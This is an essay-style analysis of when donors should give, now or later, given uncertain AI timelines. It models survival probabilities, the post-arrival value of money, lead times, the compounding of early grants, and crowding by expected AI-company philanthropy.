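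Donors who can't choose between forecasters should average the survival probabilities rather than the dates. Suppose someone finds the LEAP and August Kokotajlo forecasts equally credible and, for simplicity, treats them as forecasts of the same event. S after four years is the average of 0.89 and 0.31, which is 0.60. Averaging the two medians instead would put arrival thirteen years away and S at 0.81, understating the risk by more than half. If four years pass without the event, the longer forecast should get about 74% of the weight, because it gave that outcome a much higher probability. The chance of getting through the next four years then rises from 0.60 to 0.74.

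### The value of money after arrival

The calculations so far have used only S, which assumes that money becomes worthless on the day AI arrives. The formula q = S + (1 − S)w relaxes that assumption by adding a post-arrival value factor, w. The next table uses the constant-chance figures for a four-year wait.

| Median timeline | q if w = 0 | q if w = 0.5 | q if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.40 | 0.70 | 2.20 |
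| 7 years | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1.66 |
| 15 years | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.34 |

Moving w from 0 to 3 changes q much more than moving the median from seven years to fifteen. A shorter timeline is a reason to give sooner if w is below 1, but a reason to wait if w is above 1. If w is exactly 1, the arrival date makes no difference.

This helps explain why people with nearly identical timelines can give opposite advice. MacAskill and Davidson, who argue for saving money until an intelligence explosion, are in effect claiming that w is well above 1 for large donors. Their critics at Manifund reply in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that the risk of pandemics and nuclear war rises as AGI approaches, so society needs to become more resilient well before then. This means w is low for work on resilience.

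Other factors also make w vary by cause. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expected more money from other donors later. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) also argued that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world vastly richer and reduce the need for health charity. That implies a w below 1, and Coefficient Giving drew the usual conclusion that shorter timelines favour spending a fixed global health budget faster.

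Within a single cause, some projects keep their value much better than others. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, gives the example of alternatives to meat. If AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, laboratories will need less help from donors, and the obstacle will be regulators who won't allow its sale. Money for research then has a low w, and money for regulatory advocacy has a higher one. Conrad, who makes grants in this field, thinks that funders outside AI have mostly failed to act on a 25% to 60% chance of transformative AI within five years. If the yearly chance is constant, S after four years is 0.79 at the low end of that range and 0.48 at the high end.

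The factor w is also an average over very different outcomes. A value of 3 could mean that a dollar will reliably do three times as much good after arrival. It could also mean a 30% chance that the dollar does ten times as much good and a 70% chance that it does none, because everyone is dead, everyone is rich, or nobody respects old property rights any more. In the second case, a donor who waits will probably miss the chance to do any good with the money.

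Finally, S and w must refer to the same event. If S is the chance that no company has automated its AI research, then w must be the value of money just after one does, when courts and banks probably still function and there may be a great deal left to fund. Combining an S for automated research with a w for a fully transformed economy greatly understates how useful later money is.

### Dickens's rule for spending under uncertainty

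*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) used a mathematical model to check the intuition that nearer AI calls for faster spending on AI safety, and confirmed it under plausible assumptions. *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* (May 2026) gives a much simpler rule, prompted by Dickens's own situation. Dickens had earned a large sum at a technology start-up, put much of it into a donor-advised fund and now earned little, so the fund might hold most of what Dickens would ever donate.

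The rule starts from equal yearly gifts because early gifts can have effects that compound, while late gifts benefit from better information, and Dickens treats an even spread as a reasonable response to not knowing which matters more. With many possible dates instead of two, the donor divides the fund among them in proportion to their probability and spends each part evenly up to its date. In year T, the gift as a share of the original fund is

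**the sum of p(t)/t over every date t from T onwards**

where p(t) is the probability that the singularity comes in year t. In the earlier example with two dates, this is 0.5/5 + 0.5/10, or 15%, up to year 5, and only the second term, 5%, after that.

Dickens then applied the rule to log-normal and Pareto timelines with a median of seven years, setting the Pareto minimum at three years. Under both, the recommended giving is about 20% of the fund in the first year and less each year after that. Giving starts higher and then falls quickly under the Pareto timeline, while it is spread out somewhat more under the log-normal one.

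A donor who knew that the singularity was seven years away would give only 14% a year. Uncertainty raises the first gift because bringing a date forward raises giving more than an equal delay lowers it. Moving a date from seven years to two raises the yearly gift for that part of the fund from 14% to 50%, while moving it to twelve lowers the gift only to 8%. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, with the same seven-year median, the first gift would be about 25%, because this timeline includes a real chance of arrival within a year or two.

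Dickens recommends recalculating before each gift, since every year brings new information. Recalculating changes the plan even when there is no news. In the two-date example, 85% of the fund remains after the first gift, and the singularity is four or nine years away. The donor now divides the 85% equally between the two dates and gives 15.3% of the original fund. With yearly recalculation, the gift rises to 21% of the original fund by year 5. If the singularity doesn't arrive then, only 15% of the fund is left for the second five years, compared with 25% under the original plan. Less is left because the early date's share is spent faster, and each recalculation refills it with money from the later date's share.

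The rule leaves out a lot, much of it deliberately. It sets w to zero and treats the singularity as a single moment, though a slow transition might leave years in which money still mattered. It omits investment returns, which Dickens defends by saying that the 5% a year they expect would change little. It allows only one type of distribution at a time, though a mixture might fit a donor's beliefs better. It also ignores other donors. In a comment on the post, Peter McCluskey said that their own giving depended heavily on expecting other people to give more as they grew richer and more worried about AI.

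More importantly, the rule doesn't compare how much good a dollar does in different years. Dickens assumes an even spread when the date is known, but a donor with estimates of G and k could work out whether an even spread is right. The 20% figure is a sensible default for a donor without these estimates, but they can't use it to work out whether bringing forward another $10,000 would gain or lose 60 cents per dollar.

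### Which timelines deserve the most weight

The sums above weight each future only by its probability. But a dollar may do much more or much less good if AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines this difference, using "leverage" to mean the expected effect of someone's efforts if a given timeline is correct. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

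People who favor concentrating on short timelines usually argue that fewer people are preparing for them and that the danger of an AI takeover is greater. If AI arrives in 2027, governments will have done little to prepare, and a fast transition will leave them hardly any time to respond. A commenter on *Broad timelines* adds that work aimed at the near future is easier to target, because less will have changed by then, and that there is more chance to make a difference in riskier worlds.

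Forethought accepts the first two points but gives counterarguments. With more time, money grows, researchers train other researchers, and people understand the problem better. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. If AI comes later, the transition is also more likely to be slow, which might give donors a long period to hire AI workers for safety research. But governments and other funders would also have longer to notice the danger, and might use up the best opportunities.

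The more original part of the argument is that a donor who lowers the risk of a takeover by one percentage point achieves more if the future that follows is likely to be good. Two contributors to the note separately estimated the chance of a near-best future if there is no takeover. Each multiplied together the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having people with good enough values in charge, and then not going wrong when reflecting on those values or reconciling them with other people's.

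| AI research fully automated by | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The two disagree by a factor of three to five about how good the future is likely to be, yet both favour 2035. Compared with 2027, its value is 1.29 times as high in one estimate and 1.54 times in the other, which Forethought summarises as 30% to 50%. Power seems likelier to end up with a handful of people if AI comes very soon, and authoritarian governments seem likely to have more influence if it comes late. (The first estimate for 2045 should apparently be 0.16, judging by the figures that go into it, but this doesn't affect the comparison between 2027 and 2035.)

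A donor who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 would have to lower it by 1.3 to 1.5 points to do as much good if it arrives in 2027. Forethought thinks that well-informed researchers and policy specialists who can start work at once may well manage this. It is less convinced that funders can, because new projects could hardly make good use of tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027. It therefore advises funders who want to prevent a takeover to concentrate on timelines closer to 2035. For work to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, it tentatively favours still longer timelines.

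These numbers are weak evidence. Both contributors describe some of their inputs as guesses they can't really explain, and the note says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could have ranked short timelines highest. The method is still useful. A donor has to multiply the reduction in risk by the value of what it protects, and the usual argument for prioritizing short timelines includes only the reduction.

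To bring leverage into the calculation, weight each future by the good that a dollar given now would do in it. Suppose that S is 0.67, and call L the good a dollar does if AI arrives after the four-year wait, relative to the good it does if AI arrives during the wait. The weighted survival probability is

**S·L / (S·L + 1 − S)**

If L is 1, this equals S. With Forethought's ratios of 1.29 and 1.54, it rises to between 0.72 and 0.76. Those ratios cover only the value of the future, though, and a donor who thinks short timelines offer much larger reductions in risk could set L at 0.5, which lowers the figure to 0.50. If money is useless after arrival, a delayed gift then keeps half its value instead of two thirds. The dispute about leverage therefore affects the calculation about as much as the difference between a four-year median and a ten-year one.

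A high L doesn't always favour waiting, because money given now can also help in 2035. Forethought's examples of work that suits long timelines include outreach to students and support for politicians in junior offices, both of which need an early start. The weighted figure accounts for this only if k compares a 2030 dollar with a 2026 dollar in the same future, one where AI arrives after 2030. If k instead compares the 2030 dollar with the average good done by a 2026 dollar across all futures, it already includes the leverage, and the donor should use S without weighting it.

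## Why some interventions lose value when they are delayed

Even under the same AI timeline, the same delay can reduce the value of two gifts by very different amounts. A grant to brief legislators before a vote is worthless if it arrives after the vote, while a bednet bought in 2030 protects a child about as well as one bought in 2026. The effectiveness ratio, k, should include this difference.

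A project's *time-sensitivity* is the share of its value it loses by starting T years later, assuming transformative AI has not arrived by then and other donors spend the same amount either way. In the formula, this is 1 − k if we ignore crowding by other donors. If a million dollars would do 100 units of good in a project that starts now and 70 if the same project started in 2030, its time-sensitivity over four years is 30%.

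### What makes the date matter

Some work has to happen before a deadline. Money given in December 2026 can't affect the US midterm elections held in November, so k is already zero for that purpose. Donors seldom know the deadline this exactly. If a standards body has a 20% chance each year of settling its rules, the chance that a donor can still influence them after four years is 0.8^4, so k is 0.41. Opportunities can also recur. Manifund put spending on the 2026 election at $20 billion and expected much more in 2028, so a donor who missed the midterms still has a chance to affect who governs.

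Other projects have a long *lead time*, the time between a grant and its effect. *Broad timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives examples such as founding a research field, finishing a PhD and rising through the ranks of a government. The effects of some work also compound, because an organisation that trains researchers now will have more people to train others later. The date makes little difference for some other work, like handing out bednets, as long as people still need the help.

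Delay can also improve a project. In 2014, Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, called this problem nearsightedness: the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Ord thought that specific research done then might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because it could address the wrong risk, duplicate what others would do anyway, or take far more effort than it would with later tools. (AI systems that can do the research themselves would be an extreme case of better tools.)

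But Ord was looking decades ahead, and AI researchers' median forecast for human-level AI was then 2040. If research became ten times as valuable at a steady rate over the 26 years to 2040, it would gain about 9% a year, and a four-year delay would give a k of only 1.4.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that earlier work is better, all else being equal, because nobody knows when a risk will arrive and more people will probably work on it later. One reason all else may not be equal is nearsightedness, the difficulty of telling which work will help when a risk is still far off. Ord accepted that some research should still start early, because it can show whether a risk is real or persuade other academics to take it seriously.

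### How lead time interacts with timelines

Suppose that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next ten years, and that a project is worthless unless it takes effect before then. A project with no lead time is certain to take effect in time if it starts today, but has only a 60% chance if it starts in four years, so the delay leaves 60% of its expected value. A project that takes three years has a 70% chance if it starts now and a 30% chance if it starts in four years, so it keeps 30/70, or about 43%, of its value. A project that takes six years has a 40% chance if it starts now and no chance if it starts in four years, so it loses all of its value.

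In general, if d is the lead time, the share of value left after a delay of T years is

**S(T + d) / S(d)**

where S(t) is the chance that AI has not arrived by year t. The timelines factor, q, already covers part of this loss. It is 0.6 for all three projects, because that is the chance that AI hasn't arrived when the donor finally gives. The rest belongs in k, which is 1 for the immediate project, 0.71 for the three-year project and zero for the six-year one.

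If the yearly chance of AI's arrival is constant, a given delay reduces a project's value by the same proportion regardless of its lead time. If the median arrival time is seven years from now, a three-year project has a 74% chance of success when it starts now and 50% when it starts in four years. For a six-year project, the chances are 55% and 37%. Both projects keep 67% of their value after the four-year delay, as does a project that works immediately.

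The table shows the share of value left after a four-year delay. Its last two columns use the constant-chance and log-normal timelines from the previous section, which both have a seven-year median.

| Lead time | Equally likely over ten years | Constant yearly chance | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 67% | 79% |
| 3 years | 43% | 67% | 56% |
| 6 years | 0% | 67% | 52% |

The results differ because a delayed project runs in later years, and on the ten-year timeline, the chance of AI arriving rises each year that it hasn't yet arrived. That chance is 10% in the first year, 17% in the fifth, and 100% in the tenth. A delayed project therefore does its three years of work when AI is more likely to arrive. If the chance is constant instead, every three-year period carries the same risk, so delay adds only the risk that AI arrives before the project starts.

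Even if the chance of advanced AI arriving is the same every year, a long lead time makes a project worth less, whenever it starts. A donor should consider lead time when choosing between a fast project and a slow one. But once the donor has chosen the slow project, its long lead time is not a reason to fund it sooner.

Few forecasters believe in a fixed final date, so the first column overstates how much value slow work loses. Ord's median date for AI's arrival is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an impact and that AI has a 1 in 5 chance of arriving before then, which leaves the book with 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

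That 80% reflects how long the book takes, not the effect of starting it later. To estimate the effect of a four-year delay, we need the chance that AI takes more than nine years. Interpolating between Ord's 80% at five years and 50% at about twelve gives roughly 62%, so a book begun in 2030 would keep a bit over three quarters (62/80) of the value of one begun now. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

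Institutions that do good every year until AI arrives can lose more value from delay than the table shows. On the ten-year timeline, an agency that opens today has an expected five years of useful work. If the donor plans to open it in four years, the expected amount is 1.8 years, or 36% as much.

### Do early grants compound?

Some advocates of early giving urge employees of AI companies to sell their shares now and donate most of the money they had set aside for AI safety, rather than wait for a higher price. They argue that a grant can gain value faster than the shares. Successful charities often grow exponentially, so a charity that can hire sooner can also raise and use more money sooner.

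By a rough count from organisations' websites, which misses many academics, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and the number had grown by about 21% a year since 2010. An organisation growing at that rate would be 2.1 times as large with a four-year head start. If AI arrives on a known date while the organisation is still growing, and its size on that date is what matters, a four-year delay gives a k of 0.47.

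With q at 0.6, the break-even return is about 37% a year. Giving now is therefore much better than investing in an index fund and giving later, but worse than first investing in AI shares that return 60% a year. For giving now to be better than investing in those shares, a grant would have to cause much faster growth than the field has had on average.

Grants may also cause less growth than the average. If another funder would have paid for the same expansion a year later, the grant added one year of growth (21%) rather than four (114%). Outside events also contribute to growth. The number of people working on AI policy and other non-technical safety work rose from about 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025, and the growth sped up around 2023, soon after ChatGPT made AI a public issue. Some of those people would probably have joined regardless of what donors had done earlier.

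MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, provides some of the best evidence on whether early grants lead to more growth. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, it has trained 446 fellows in four years. About 80% of alumni now work on AI safety or security, and around 10%, or roughly 45 people, have co-founded start-ups in the field, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. These organisations can then hire and train other people.

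It is hard to say how many of them would have done the same without the fellowship. In a 2025 MATS survey with 123 respondents, 32 alumni credited it with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a better résumé may only affect which of two good candidates gets a job. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply. Comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative, and there should be plenty of these applicants, since about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026.

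The lead time for training a junior researcher looks short. The initial MATS programme lasts 12 weeks, and *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reported that 61% of fellows were working full-time on AI safety within five months of finishing. Publications seem to take longer. In the 2025 survey, 33% to 40% of respondents from the two newest cohorts had published something since MATS, compared with 64% to 100% in earlier cohorts, although each cohort had only 4 to 20 respondents. On the ten-year timeline, work with a one-year lead time keeps 56% of its value after a four-year delay, only slightly less than the 60% for work with no lead time.

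Mentors take much longer to train. MATS has about 100 mentors for its 120 fellows, so it can't expand much without finding more people who already have years of research experience. Money can pay for more places quickly, but a shortage of mentors in 2030 would be hard to fix that year. Kidd, writing for MATS, described plans to expand two yearly cohorts from 100 fellows to 120, add a third cohort and start a residency of one to two years. The residency might ease the shortage if its graduates stay and teach.

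Growth also levels off, which reduces the advantage of an early start. Ord observes that a movement grows quickly until it has recruited most of the people who are easy to reach, and that its growth is then better thought of as a one-off improvement. Suppose an organisation starts with 10 staff and grows by 21% a year until it reaches 40, when it runs out of good projects. If AI arrives in ten years, an organisation that starts now will have 40 staff, and one that starts in four years will have 31. The later organisation will be 78% of the size of the earlier one, compared with 47% if growth had no limit. If AI takes fifteen years, both reach 40, and the early start adds only four more years of work at full size.

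Ord's example of compounding is Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. He and MacAskill launched it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord credits it with thousands of times the impact he would have had by giving alone. Some members would surely have given anyway, but even if nine in ten would have, starting it early was still an excellent decision.

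### Policy relationships and preparation for later money

Advocates of selling AI shares early think the case is particularly strong for policy work. Earning legislators' trust takes years, and an accident could create an opening for new laws at any time. Small measures can also expand over time. Social Security began modestly, and the limited Civil Rights Act of 1957 came before the much stronger acts of 1964 and 1965. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small US government body, might grow in the same way.

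These examples show that small programmes can grow into large ones, but not how often, because they leave out programmes that stayed small or were later abolished by legislators. The civil rights movement may also have produced both the weak 1957 act and the stronger laws that followed. Even if the 1957 act was essential, the first major law to follow it took seven years. On a timeline with a seven-year median, there is an even chance that AI would arrive before such a follow-up.

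The argument about relationships is stronger, since trust takes years to build and can't be bought during a crisis. But relationships also lapse when officials change jobs or lose elections. If a fifth of an advocate's contacts leave each year, only 41% remain after four years, so relationships built with a 2026 grant would need further grants to stay useful in 2030.

Once voters care strongly about AI, politicians will pay more attention to them and probably less to lobbyists, which is a reason to spend earlier. But a disaster that frightens voters could let a modest campaign win a law that no campaign could win today. A donor might reasonably pay for policy staff and relationships now and keep money in reserve for such a campaign.

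MacAskill wants large donors to hold back most of their money, but Manifund quotes him as saying that the best giving today will often be whatever enables donors to give faster and more effectively at the crucial time. Manifund replies that many ordinary grants already do this. A new organisation needs time to work out what to do and to earn outsiders' trust, and funders learn from seeing which of their grants succeed. The two sides disagree more about how many of today's grants count as preparation than about whether preparation is valuable.

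The value of a grant that prepares for later giving depends on how much money comes later. Suppose a $10 million grant creates an organisation that allows donors to spend $500 million 4% more effectively in 2030. If the donors come, that is worth an extra $20 million of giving. If there is only a 60% chance that they will come, its expected value is $12 million. The grant has to come before the donations it prepares for, so it loses this value if it is delayed too long.

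Coefficient Giving increased its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations so that grantees could hire staff and expand into new regions, which would prepare them to use much more money later. It warned, however, that the expected funding might well not arrive. The Anthropic co-founders' pledges are one reason to expect it, and IHP's *The new global health philanthropists are in a hurry to do good* (2026) reports that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, has described global health as a growing focus for Anthropic. Coefficient Giving also finds that health programmes scale up more readily than advocacy or scientific research, which suggests that AI safety groups may need to start expanding even earlier.

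### Global health when AI may come soon

The biologist in *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines?* wanted to give to global health now because nobody would need the help after a good transition. This is compatible with the principle that a life counts the same in any year. If the same money could save 200 children at either date, the principle would give no reason to prefer either, and investment returns would favour waiting. The biologist could accept this and still expect fewer children to need saving later. In the formula, k is then about 1, and all the urgency comes from q.

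The argument for giving now therefore depends on whether poor people will stop needing help. Caleb Maresca worried that AI could replace almost all human labour and leave billions of people without work or savings. Money saved until then might do more good than money given today. Jackson Wagner answered that this is a rather specific vision of the future and a poor basis for saving everything. Tristan Cook thought that money would most likely be useless after superintelligence. If a donor gives Maresca's scenario a 20% chance, thinks a dollar would do three times as much good in it as today, and expects money to be useless otherwise, then w, the expected value of a saved dollar relative to a dollar given now, is 0.6. The argument for giving now is then much weaker than it would be if w were zero.

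The possibility of extinction also reduces the value of giving now. A child saved in 2026 who dies in an AI catastrophe in 2033 gains seven years of life instead of about sixty. If the yearly chance of extinction is constant, shortened lives reduce the value of a gift by the same proportion whether it is made now or later, so the ratio between the two values stays the same, as it does for projects with a lead time. If the transition goes well, a child who survives until AI arrives might gain far more than sixty healthy years, which is a reason to save people before then.

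Short timelines may affect which programme a donor should fund even more than when the donor should give. Suppose one programme provides pain relief that does 1 unit of good immediately, and another, for the same cost, provides schooling that does 0.2 units a year for twenty years. Without AI, schooling does four times as much good. If its benefits stop when AI arrives, schooling does 1.8 units if the median forecast for AI's arrival is seven years away, and slightly less than 1 if it is three years away. In the three-year case, pain relief is the better choice.

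Some global health work is also urgent for reasons unrelated to AI. After the US government froze billions of dollars in foreign aid in early 2025, GiveWell (2025) expected to commit more than $40 million to the urgent needs this created, including malaria campaigns. A campaign delayed by a year cannot help children who die of malaria in the meantime. Conrad points out that funders mostly failed to prepare for the effects of a second Trump term, even though Trump had about a 50% chance of winning the 2024 election.

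Conrad thinks they are now making the same mistake with AI. Mousa, a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, acknowledges that global health philanthropists have historically assumed the future would be much like the past. Coefficient Giving has invited proposals for research, policy work and health programmes suited to a world transformed by AI. Some of this work could be much more time-sensitive than bednets, because it has to be ready before the change it prepares for.

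### A discount rate for each cause

In a 2025 article in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Jacob Harold proposed giving each cause its own "issue discount rate" to reflect how much more valuable it is to act now than later. This rate depends only on how the problem changes over time, so unlike the social discount rates that governments use, it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a future life is worth less than a present one.

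Harold describes homelessness as a largely linear problem, the sum of many separate cases, while an infectious disease grows exponentially if nobody controls it. If infections grow by 30% a year, preventing one now prevents 2.9 infections in the fourth year. A dollar that would prevent one infection whether it was spent now or in four years is therefore worth only 35% as much in four years, equivalent to an issue discount rate of 23% a year. But epidemics level off, just as organisations do, so the rate would fall as fewer people were left to infect.

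Harold's main example is the Aaron Diamond Foundation, which decided in 1987 to spend all its money within a decade. By 1997 it had given away $220 million, most of it for AIDS research. Harold calls this research essential to later progress against the disease, but doesn't estimate how much of it other funders would have paid for, or how much later they would have done so.

A single rate works badly for problems with tipping points, such as an ethnic conflict that a massacre turns into a war. Action may be worth almost as much next year as this year, then nothing the year after. Harold accepts that nobody can calculate these rates precisely or predict most tipping points, and suggests ranking causes by urgency. For AI, the donor would still have to include q separately, because Harold's rate describes the problem rather than the chance that money becomes useless.

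Even a good ranking of causes would hide large differences in urgency between the interventions within each one. Harold gives the preservation of rare languages as a case where saving may be appropriate, because the work needs long-term funding. But someone has to record the last fluent speakers while they are alive, so only spending on the archive can be delayed while the endowment grows.

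## Diminishing returns and other donors' money

A project that would do as much good in 2030 as in 2026 can still be a better use of money in 2026, because much richer donors may soon fund it. Time-sensitivity is only one part of the effectiveness ratio, k. The other part, crowding, depends on how much other people will spend at each date and how quickly the value of extra money falls as total spending grows.

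### The crowding calculation

If other donors spend F on a field in a year, a common assumption is that an extra dollar does an amount of good proportional to

**F^(−η)**

where η, the Greek letter eta, sets how steeply returns diminish. At η = 0, the dollar does the same good however much others spend. At η = 0.5, doubling F cuts its value by 29%, and at η = 1 doubling F halves it. Economists call the last case *logarithmic returns*, because each doubling of total spending adds the same amount of good.

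The crowding part of k is the multiple by which others' spending rises, raised to the power −η. The table also gives the annual return that would offset crowding alone over a four-year wait.

| Others' spending rises | Crowding part of k, η = 0.5 | Return needed | Crowding part of k, η = 1 | Return needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.58 | 15% | 0.33 | 32% |
| 5 times | 0.45 | 22% | 0.20 | 50% |
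| 10 times | 0.32 | 33% | 0.10 | 78% |

With logarithmic returns, a fivefold rise in a field's funding over four years cuts the value of an extra dollar to 0.2 of what it was. Multiplying this by the share of a project's value that survives the delay gives k, so a project that loses 30% of its value over those four years has a k of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Under this assumption, a donor's savings have to grow as fast as everyone else's giving just to offset the crowding, and MacAskill and Manifund disagree about whether AI shares would grow that fast.

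The values 0.5 and 1 are conventions rather than measurements. Estimating η requires knowing how much good the marginal dollar did at two levels of spending. If a funder triples its budget and its weakest grant falls from 10 units of good per million dollars to 6, then η is ln(10/6)/ln 3, or 0.47. If the weakest grant falls to 4 units, η is 0.83. After a tenfold rise in spending, an extra dollar would keep 34% of its value in the first case and 15% in the second, so a modest error in judging one grant can more than double the estimated value of an extra dollar.

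In global health, researchers can at least compare the cost of saving a life before and after a budget grows, though other things change too. For example, the American aid cuts of 2025 created cheap opportunities that had not existed the year before. AI safety has no agreed unit of good, so an estimate would have to rest on grantmakers' opinions of their own best and worst grants. Money and opportunities also tend to arrive together. If ChatGPT drew both donors and talented researchers into the field, the weakest grant may have stayed about as good as before, and a comparison that ignored the new researchers would make η look close to zero.

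### Kaufman's example

In December 2025, Anthropic was reportedly considering a stock market listing, and many of its early employees had some sympathy with effective altruism. Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of engineered pandemics, argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) that donors with similar aims should give before those employees did. In his example, other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor with $200,000 can give all of it now or split it evenly between the two years.

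The choice concerns only the second $100,000. It would raise the charity's income from $1.1 million to $1.2 million (9%) if given this year, or from $10 million to $10.1 million (1%) if given next year. With logarithmic returns, it does ln(1.2/1.1) = 0.0870 units of good this year and ln(10.1/10) = 0.00995 next year, so giving this year does about 8.7 times as much good. With η = 0.5, it still does about three times as much. Under logarithmic returns, waiting would do as much good only if the $100,000 grew to $909,000 within a year.

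When a reader asked how close to logarithmic typical charities' returns are, Kaufman replied that the argument was less about that than about the value of smooth funding. A charity that goes from $1.2 million to $10 million has a slightly easier year than one that goes from $1.1 million to $10.1 million. But $100,000 changes the size of that jump only a little, and most of the 8.7 comes from diminishing returns.

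The example also depends on other donors' large gifts arriving the next year, and these have taken longer. Anthropic listed in November 2026, seven months before the median date on the prediction market that Kaufman cited, but many employees' shares stay locked up until spring 2027. Someone who kept the second $100,000 until December 2026 has probably lost little to crowding so far, because they can still give it before the other donors' money arrives.

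Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, who wrote the 2013 essay *Giving now vs. later*, had given away half of their income since 2014. In 2025 they drew on their savings and gave 81%. One reason was that newly rich donors would probably give more soon, and early money could help build organisations able to use those donations. Kaufman put more weight on the possibility that the next few years will decide whether very powerful AI arrives safely. He also thought that extra savings would improve the couple's own lives only if the world stayed fairly normal, which he considered increasingly unlikely. Their decision rested more on the timelines factor and time-sensitivity than on crowding.

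### How much new money is coming

Forecasts of giving by people newly rich from AI tend to conflate what they have pledged, what they will give each year, and what will reach a particular field. In May 2026, Ransohoff estimated in *The third wave of American philanthropy* that the pledged wealth was about $370 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns 26% of OpenAI, accounted for $220 billion of this, Anthropic's founders for $90 billion and its employees for $60 billion.

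The Anthropic part has since grown. TechCrunch estimated that the company's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledge, were worth $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) breaks this down into about $23 billion pledged by employees, roughly $53 billion that the company would add in matching gifts, and the rest in a new Public Benefit Fund that holds 5% of the company. The shares sold for $83 in the listing and closed at $126 on 4 December, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. The table values each pool at both prices and keeps Ransohoff's valuation of OpenAI.

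| Pool | At $83 a share | At $126 a share | When money could start to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion | $170 billion | partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Employees' pledges and company match | $66 billion | $101 billion | mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $107 billion | no timetable |
| OpenAI Foundation | $221 billion | $221 billion | no timetable |
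| Total | about $470 billion | about $600 billion | |

These sums change daily. Anthropic's share price ranged from $73.85 to $128.27 between 25 November and 4 December (*Anthropic Aktie*, 2026), which moved the value of the founders' pledge alone by more than $70 billion. OpenAI is reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion and may list as early as 2027 (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). At that valuation, its foundation's stake would be worth $325 billion.

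Yearly giving is even harder to predict. Ransohoff assumed that donors would want to spend 10% of the total each year, or $37 billion, and that this could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors spent 15%. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, considered about $400 billion and 10% reasonable rough figures, but warned that the range of possible outcomes was very wide. In the same discussion, the political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that even in earlier waves of philanthropy the wealthy gave away only 1% to 1.5% a year. Donors with $600 billion would give $60 billion a year at 10% but only $9 billion at 1.5%, so uncertainty about the payout rate matters more than the swings in the share price.

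Reich thought that the estimate could also be too low, because donors who expect AI to bring abundance soon have good reason to hurry.

Only a small part of this will go to AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses a scenario model that starts with the pledged wealth and allows for how much of it donors can sell, how fast they pay it out and which causes they choose. Funding for AI safety, strictly defined, was $0.22 billion in 2025. In the base case, it rises to $0.41 billion in 2027 and $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays roughly flat until 2035. Anthropic's founders supply about $3.7 billion a year of this, and the OpenAI Foundation the rest.

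The jump is sharp because the model includes only those two sources, and both start paying in 2028. It leaves out Anthropic's employees, who can give sooner. Their money will probably go to effective altruist and AI safety groups, according to TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions. If they gave away 10% of their $101 billion a year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would gain $1 billion a year, more than twice the model's estimate of its total funding in 2027. The founders' contribution also looks low at current prices. The model uses a value of $78 billion for their pledge. At the December share price, they would give about $8 billion a year if their giving rose in proportion.

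Anthropic's founders already have some of their money in cash. *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (WGCU, 2026) reports that they sold more than 23 million shares in the listing. Those shares came to about $1.9 billion before tax, more than eight times what the AI safety field received in 2025, though nobody has announced how much of it will go to charity or when.

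### Which money belongs in F

New money reduces the value of a donor's gifts much more in some fields than in others. An extra $40 billion a year would raise American charitable giving, about $617 billion in 2025, by 6%. If returns are logarithmic, each dollar from a donor who cares about American charity in general would then do 6% less good. AI safety might receive thirty times as much money as before, so the good done by each dollar given there would fall far more.

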